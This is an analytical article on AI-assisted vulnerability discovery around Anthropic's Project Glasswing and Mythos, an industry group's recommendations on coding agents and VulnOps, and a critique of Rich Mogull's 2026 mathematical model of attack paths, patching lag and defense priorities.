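The last row has two numbers because Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes while its dashboard showed 421. On either count, about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached anyone who could fix them. The biggest delay was therefore in checking and reporting. Maintainers were also slow. By late May they had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, though the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had barely started, and Anthropic thought it had missed some unannounced patches. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

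It's also unclear how serious the findings are. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62.4%. Garrity, of the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, later compared ratings in the ledger and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. A maintainer may understate how serious a flaw in their own code is, but also knows whether an attacker can reach it.

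Bruce Schneier, a prominent security writer who contributed to the briefing, is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the program "a fantastic PR move" and rejects the popular belief that Mythos is better than other companies' models at finding flaws. He finds it strange that almost none of the flaws have been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and the queue of flaws waiting to be checked largely explains why so few have been patched. The Firefox test doesn't show whether Mythos is better than other companies' models, since it compared two Anthropic models.

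Anthropic has since made the early-access arrangement larger and more permanent. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it said existing members would move into a larger program through which security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models.

### What the group tells companies to do

Evron, Mogull and Lee consider AI vulnerability discovery mature enough to use now. They tell companies to ask an agent for a security review of some of their own code this week, and to work toward having AI review all code before it goes into a product. They suggest commercial tools from Anthropic and OpenAI and several free ones. Their recommendation of two of the free tools isn't independent, though the tools may be good. OpenAnt comes from Evron's company, and Mogull's June paper credits Evron with Raptor.

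The group's second major recommendation is that everyone in security should use coding agents, which write and run software in response to ordinary requests. In the briefing they list several jobs besides programming:

- sorting new patches by urgency and testing them
- attacking the company's own systems to look for weaknesses
- collecting the evidence that auditors ask for
- investigating and responding to incidents

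They want managers to require this, because voluntary programs haven't overcome cultural resistance. They also say getting started is easier than using Excel. That may be true of a first experiment, but Mozilla's engineers needed a lot of trial and error to build a reliable system.

Mogull has used AI this way himself. According to Techstrong TV's *Bridging the Gap* (2026), he told the interviewer Alan Shimel at the RSA Conference in March about using code that AI generated on the spot during a live incident. Shimel writes that the story illustrated both the promise of these tools and their unpredictability. It is an anecdote, but it suggests a sensible use for AI-generated code. Investigators often need a small program to search one set of logs once, and they can check its output before acting on it. Using AI-generated code to change a live system during an emergency is much riskier.

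The group's advice increases a danger that Mogull described in February. Coding agents often have broad access, and the briefing calls them "insecure by default". The group tells companies to start requiring agents this week, but the separate project to defend them starts this month and takes 45 days. The group says that controls and human oversight have to accompany adoption, but a hurried manager who reads only the dates could easily adopt agents before the controls are in place.

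For the longer term, the group wants every company to build VulnOps, or vulnerability operations, a permanent team that uses automation to continuously look for and fix unknown flaws. Evron and Schneier proposed the idea with Heather Adkins, Google's head of security, in October 2025. VulnOps is modeled on DevOps, in which the people who write software also help run it and automate its testing and release. A VulnOps team would search both the company's own code and the products it buys, decide which findings matter, and send fixes through an automated process. The group recommends that companies start within six months and have VulnOps working within twelve.

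For code the company owns, this is roughly what Mozilla built. It's less convincing for purchased software, because a customer that finds a flaw in a vendor's accounting program can report it and isolate the program but normally can't repair it. The team could even make matters worse by producing more findings than anybody can check, so the group says to plan from the start for triage, the sorting of findings by importance.

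The group admits that its timetable may be unrealistic and that some of its advice conflicts. Waiting before installing an update protects against tampered software but leaves known flaws unfixed for longer. Resilient Cyber supports mandatory use of agents but points out that most organizations struggled with the basics even before AI. SecurityWeek's *'Mythos-Ready' Security* criticizes the plan for never mentioning backups, even though some attackers will want to destroy data.

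### Defensive products and vendor claims

The group is much less impressed by AI products sold for defense. It says most are not yet mature and lag behind the attackers' tools. Its list of risks includes "AI hype", because security managers who are tired of exaggerated claims may also dismiss a real change. Mogull made a similar complaint in 2023, when he said no product at the RSA Conference could match the excitement about AI.

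By the 2026 conference, vendors were promoting agents that could investigate alerts and draft responses. An attendee from the technology company TCG wrote in *RSAC 2026* (2026) that a truly autonomous security operations center, the team that watches for attacks, was "not here yet". Analysts at S&P Global (2026) saw undeniable potential for agents to handle the volume of security data if they became reliable.

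In June, Mogull made a different criticism, writing that AI is changing security "not in the ways often claimed". He accepts that AI helps analysts read logs, spot unusual activity and investigate incidents, and calls these uses well established. But he objects that they don't reduce the number of systems a company has to defend or the number of attack paths. He writes that an operations center that responds ten times faster doesn't help much if the company still runs 500 old systems it should have retired a decade ago.

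That is a stronger argument than saying the products don't work, because it will still apply when they improve. But speed matters a little more than the argument implies. If an intruder needs an hour to get from a compromised laptop to the customer database, a team that reacts in ten minutes can stop the theft even though the path still exists.

### Who can act on the findings

Mogull thinks using AI to find flaws can do more than speed up existing work, because attackers can never use a flaw that defenders find and fix first. Whether defenders fix it first depends on who finds it. His June paper divides defenders into software makers, platform providers, companies that buy software, and open-source maintainers, and he expects the first two groups to get most of the benefit.

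Software makers, such as Mogull's example of Mozilla, gain if they can test and release fixes quickly. Platform providers run services that many customers share, so a single repair can protect all of them, but they are also all exposed if the service fails. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, is one such provider. It told Anthropic that Mythos had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity.

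Open-source maintainers can change their code but often have little time or money to do it. Security reports to Linux kernel maintainers rose from two a week to ten, and although many of the early reports described bugs that didn't exist, the later ones described real bugs. Mogull's categories overlap here, since Firefox is open source too. Mozilla could handle so many reports because it has paid engineers and an efficient release process, so those seem to matter more than whether the code is open. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organizations. This may help, but it is small compared with the $100 million in Mythos credits Anthropic promised for Glasswing.

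Companies that buy most of their software mainly get a longer list of problems. They can install patches, change settings and isolate systems, but they must wait for someone else to fix the code. They do better with programs they wrote themselves. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the patching went faster than in its open-source work largely because the businesses owned the code.

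Buyers also benefit when their suppliers fix more flaws, but only after they install the updates. One release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. More patches mean more work for a company that already can't keep up with updates, and they give attackers more clues about the flaws it hasn't fixed. This is one reason Mogull wants small organizations to move to hosted services. A hospital's browsers can install Mozilla's fixes automatically, but someone still has to find a safe time to restart the firewall.

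## The June 2026 paper: a mathematical model of attack and defense

On 16 June 2026 the CSA published Mogull's *Core Collapse: The Mathematics of AI Security Asymmetry*, which tries to put his argument into equations. Mogull calls the model conceptual and says its numbers are illustrations drawn from experience, not measurements. He compares it to the Drake equation, which multiplies several unknown quantities to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy might be sending out signals. That equation is useful for showing how the quantities combine, even though nobody can fill in their values. Mogull's model can likewise show what follows from his assumptions, but it can't prove that attackers are winning. His ranking of defenses also follows from those assumptions less easily than he suggests.

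### Paths and layers

The main equation gives the chance that an attacker reaches a particular objective, such as a customer database:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers b)

Here b is the chance that an attacker gets past one layer of defense, and ∏ means "multiply together". They have to get past every layer on a path, so the product of the b's is the chance that the path works. One minus that product is the chance that it fails. Multiplying those results for all the paths gives the chance that every path fails, and one minus that is the chance that at least one works.

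In Mogull's example, each path has three layers, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each layer. A single path works with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 100 paths, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Adding layers lowers that chance, while adding paths raises it because the attacker needs only one to work. This is another form of the limited search in the February essay.

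A second example compares two routes to a database in Amazon's cloud. A direct attack has to defeat a patched flaw (probability 0.0001), segmentation (0.01) and encryption (0.0001). The attacker can also phish a developer's personal computer and take the cloud credentials stored in its browser. The chance of that working is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045%. Mogull gives the probability of the direct attack as 10⁻⁹, but the product is 10⁻¹⁰. His conclusion holds with either figure, because the developer's computer accounts for practically all the risk and better encryption on the database would barely change the total.

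The equation treats paths as independent. Mogull concedes that they aren't, since one stolen administrator password may open many paths, though a single control may also close many. The equation also has no unit of time, so the 9.5% isn't a risk per month or per year.

### Three ways to shrink the problem

Mogull names three ways for defenders to have less to defend: transfer, reduction and isolation.

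Transfer means moving to outside providers, as Mogull urged small organizations to do in February. A company that does this joins a large group of customers whom attackers constantly scan for exposed credentials. Reduction means switching systems off for good, which he considers the most underused option. It is slow because often no one has the authority to shut old systems down, and most companies add new systems faster than they retire old ones.

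Isolation keeps the systems but removes connections between them. If a company has 1,000 systems and each can reach every other, there are about a million connections. Dividing the systems into 20 zones of 50, with one controlled link from each zone to each other zone, leaves about 50,000. The attacker then has far fewer paths to choose from, although the number of paths doesn't fall by exactly the same proportion, because a path can use several connections. Mogull thinks isolation is the best long-term option and also the most expensive, because many old applications were designed on the assumption that they can reach everything. He describes Zero Trust as the systematic version of isolation.

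He estimates that mature organizations that pursue all three aggressively often shrink the problem to 40–50% of its original size. The figure comes from his consulting work, mostly with companies moving to the cloud, and he says it isn't validated. He adds that a 10% cut can matter more than a 50% cut if the smaller cut removes the login routes to the most valuable systems.

For the paths that remain, Mogull distinguishes three types of security boundary:

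- Path-deleting boundaries remove a route, as when a firewall rule stops office laptops from connecting to production databases.
- Inline boundaries leave the route open but make it harder to follow. Encryption and a second proof of identity at login are examples.
- Detective boundaries are the decoys he recommended in February, which reveal an intruder who touches them.

Mogull writes that a path deleted on a diagram may still be reachable in the running system. A rule may block the network connection while a cloud role or an old access token offers another way in, and a forgotten exception can reopen the route later. He therefore wants companies to keep testing whether the path is gone.

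Mogull also recognizes that decoys are better at detecting attackers than at slowing them down. If a fifth of the systems that an attacker can see are fake, an attacker who picks at random needs only 1.25 tries on average to hit a real one. But an attacker who has to examine ten systems has an 89% chance of touching at least one decoy. Decoys stop working if attackers can recognize them, and Mogull warns that AI may help attackers do this.

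### Is deleting a path better than hardening it?

Mogull ranks path deletion above inline hardening, but his equation alone doesn't support this ranking. In the 100-path example, deleting half the paths cuts the risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. Halving every b cuts it to 1.2%, because the improvement multiplies across three layers and makes each path eight times less likely to work. A company would have to delete 87 or 88 of the 100 paths to reduce the risk as much.

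The ranking therefore needs further premises. The table applies Mogull's equation to a company that has done nothing, one that has halved every b, and one that has deleted 90 paths.

| Chance of a breach | 100 paths, b = 10% | 100 paths, b = 5% | 10 paths, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| AI doubles every b | 55% | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| AI raises every b to 20% | 55% | 55% | 7.7% |
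| One layer fails on every path | 63% | 22% | 9.6% |

If AI doubles every b, the risk is 55% with 100 paths, 7.7% with ten, and 9.5% for the hardened company, so hardening does nearly as well as deletion. Deletion is clearly better only if AI cancels the hardening, leaving every control equally weak however good it was before. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of the AI arms race, assumes something in between. Attackers' AI erodes the defenses already in place, but each further investment in that AI erodes them less than the one before.

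Shared failures support Mogull's case more. He notes that a single zero-day or a compromised administrator account can defeat several layers at once. In the table's last row, the attacker automatically gets past one layer on every path, and the hardened company faces more than twice the risk of the company with ten paths. But the comparison assumes that the deleted paths stay deleted. An intruder with the right administrator account could rewrite the firewall rules and restore those paths.

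Either method could be cheaper. Halving every b may require improving as many as 300 separate controls, while one rule can delete dozens of paths. But Mogull says isolation can take a large company years. The sensible choice depends on which paths a company can remove cheaply, and his equation doesn't include costs.

### Finding flaws and installing fixes

The breach equation takes the defenses as given. To describe how flaws appear and disappear, Mogull uses separate equations, beginning with a race to find them. If attackers discover hidden flaws at rate μa and defenders at rate μd, the share that attackers find first is roughly:

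μa / (μa + μd)

If attackers are twice as fast as defenders, they find two-thirds of the flaws first. If AI then makes both sides ten times faster, attackers still find two-thirds first. AI increases the attackers' share only if it speeds them up more than it speeds up defenders. Mogull has no measured rates to show that it does.

A defender who finds a flaw first must still patch it before an attacker finds it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a patch is in place before any attacker finds the flaw. Suppose each side needs a year on average to find a given flaw, and the defender then needs two months to patch it. By this formula, attackers find 57% of flaws before the patch is in place. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws but patching still takes two months, each side is still equally likely to find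 a flaw first, but attackers find 81% of flaws before the patch is in place. This result supports Mogull's worry about slow repair better than his own ratio does.

Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers attracting more attackers to a flaw while it remains open. In their example, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average before the defender patches it. Doubling the AI capability of both sides makes the average infinite, because the number of attackers then grows faster than defenders can discover flaws, and the few flaws that stay hidden for a long time attract enormous numbers of exploits. But this result depends on doubling the rate at which attackers arrive without doubling the rate at which each one finishes and leaves. If that second rate doubled too, the same formula would give about seven exploits.

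Mogull models the number of exploitable flaws, V, with the equation dV/dt = −αV + ν. New flaws arrive at rate ν, and defenders remove a fraction α of them in each period. V settles at ν/α, where removals equal arrivals. If 100 flaws arrive each month and defenders remove a quarter of the total each month, V settles at 400. Halving the arrivals or doubling the removal rate would lower that to 200, but V never reaches zero while new flaws keep arriving.

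This is optimistic because it assumes defenders fix more flaws whenever they have more to fix. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) instead gives each system a fixed repair capacity, so the backlog keeps growing once new findings exceed that capacity. Verizon's figures fit a fixed capacity better, since organizations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws as the number of those flaws grew.

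Mogull calls the delay between learning of a risk and reducing it "institutional lag." For a serious flaw in a traditional data center, he estimates a lag of 30 to 100 days, averaging about 60, while attackers start within one to seven days. He adds up the extra risk over the days between the start of attacks and the repair. If attacks start on day five, cutting the repair time from 60 days to 30 shortens that period from 55 days to 25.

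He claims that this does more than improving a boundary. In his comparison, a company cuts its bypass probabilities from 1% to 0.5%, which might lower the risk of a breach from 10% to 5%. But each change is roughly a halving, so the example doesn't show that speed is better. He also assumes, in effect, that only one layer on each path improves. If all three did, the risk would be about 1.3% by his own equation. And halving the window halves the risk only if attacks are spread evenly across it. A company that patches on day 30 gains little if most attackers come in the first week.

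An earlier model better supports his emphasis on lag. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used published data on how long patches and exploits take. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, they estimated that the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly would make little difference, because installing them takes much longer. Faster installation would help considerably, even if attackers could write exploits instantly.

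Mogull is less careful about delays on the attackers' side. He reasons that if AI makes attackers ten times better at choosing targets and five times better at exploiting them, they become 50 times more capable. Multiplying the two figures is right if attackers pick targets ten times as likely to be compromised and attack five times as many. If choosing and exploiting are successive steps in one job, the slower step limits the gain, just as installation limits the defenders' gain. He acknowledges that attackers still need infrastructure and knowledge of the target, but says they can reuse much of that work.

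### What to do first

Mogull puts the defenses in this order:

1. Delete attack paths, cut institutional lag, and find flaws in the company's own code before release, all at the same time.
2. Harden the paths that remain.
3. Deploy decoys.
4. Map the company's own attack paths.

Mogull wants the top three jobs to run in parallel because different teams own them. Network architects can divide systems into zones while the people who run the software speed up patching, partly through VulnOps. Mapping is an odd choice for last place, since nobody can delete a path they haven't found. Mogull says mapping should guide everything above it, and he acknowledges that decoys can also be deployed out of order.

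He then partly undoes the parallel ranking by writing that faster patching on its own "just helps you lose more slowly". That is too harsh, because a patch installed before the attacker arrives prevents the breach. The remark fits repairs that begin after a break-in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) separates the two cases in a model of attacks on AI systems. In the model, finding flaws early prevents compromises, while faster repair afterward can shorten a compromise without making it less likely.

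Faghani compared repair and segmentation in a simulated network of 260 systems, where a few central systems connect to many others and AI has made discovery eight times faster. The final risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with segmentation and 0.623 with both. Doubling repair capacity therefore left less risk than segmentation, although Faghani argues that segmentation can work better in networks like this. The data are synthetic, and the simulated segmentation weakened connections by 60% instead of removing them, which makes it closer to Mogull's inline boundaries. The result is a warning about half-finished segmentation, which many companies are likely to have during a project that takes years.

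### Will the advantage last?

Mogull calls the attackers' advantage "current, not eternal". He expects AI to catch more flaws while programmers are still writing the code, which would lower ν. In Techstrong TV's *The Cyber Core Collapse*, recorded soon after the Mythos announcement, he predicted that, after a rough transition, attackers and defenders would be balanced on new code because both would use the same AI systems. In June he went further and wrote that defenders should eventually get past equilibrium, though he gives no date. Anthropic, which sells the models, also expects far safer software after a risky interim period.

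The equations allow this outcome but don't predict it. AI also makes code cheaper to write, as Chris Farris pointed out in March. If AI halves the number of flaws per program but companies write four times as many programs, ν doubles.

Mogull makes an exception for old software. His examples include a factory controller that runs on a ten-year-old operating system kernel and a custom program whose developer left in 2014. A patch may not exist, or may break other programs that depend on the old behavior. He expects ν for such systems to stay roughly where it is. But his definition of ν includes old flaws that attackers newly discover, so ν should rise as AI makes attackers better at finding them. Isolating or retiring these systems may be the only realistic defense.

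The research firm Futurum has published a rival explanation with a gloomier forecast. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues that attackers can easily check whether they succeeded and defenders cannot. An exploit either runs or it doesn't, so developers can train a model on thousands of attempts and score each one automatically. A defender who sees no breach may be safe, or may not yet have faced an attacker who can get in. Montenegro attributes the gap between attack and defense to the lack of an easy test, rather than to how much defenders have to cover and how long they take to act, as Mogull does. He doesn't think larger models will supply such a test, and he expects more capable models to widen the gap about as often as they narrow it.

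This explains why AI became good at exploits so quickly, but it fits some kinds of defense better than others. Mozilla's agents already used the attacker's kind of test when they hunted for bugs, and engineers can rerun that test after the fix. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes matches in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems, and the defenders did reasonably well. When a defense counted only if it kept services running, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of getting in. That doesn't prove the sides were equal, but it makes a large built-in advantage for attackers seem unlikely.

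Montenegro's diagnosis differs from Mogull's, but he recommends many of the same measures, including segmentation and faster patching, because a team can check whether a fix is in place or whether one system can still reach another. A company can run the test he has in mind itself, by trying to connect from an office laptop to the production database. Futurum advises technology companies, including some that Montenegro names as suppliers of these controls.
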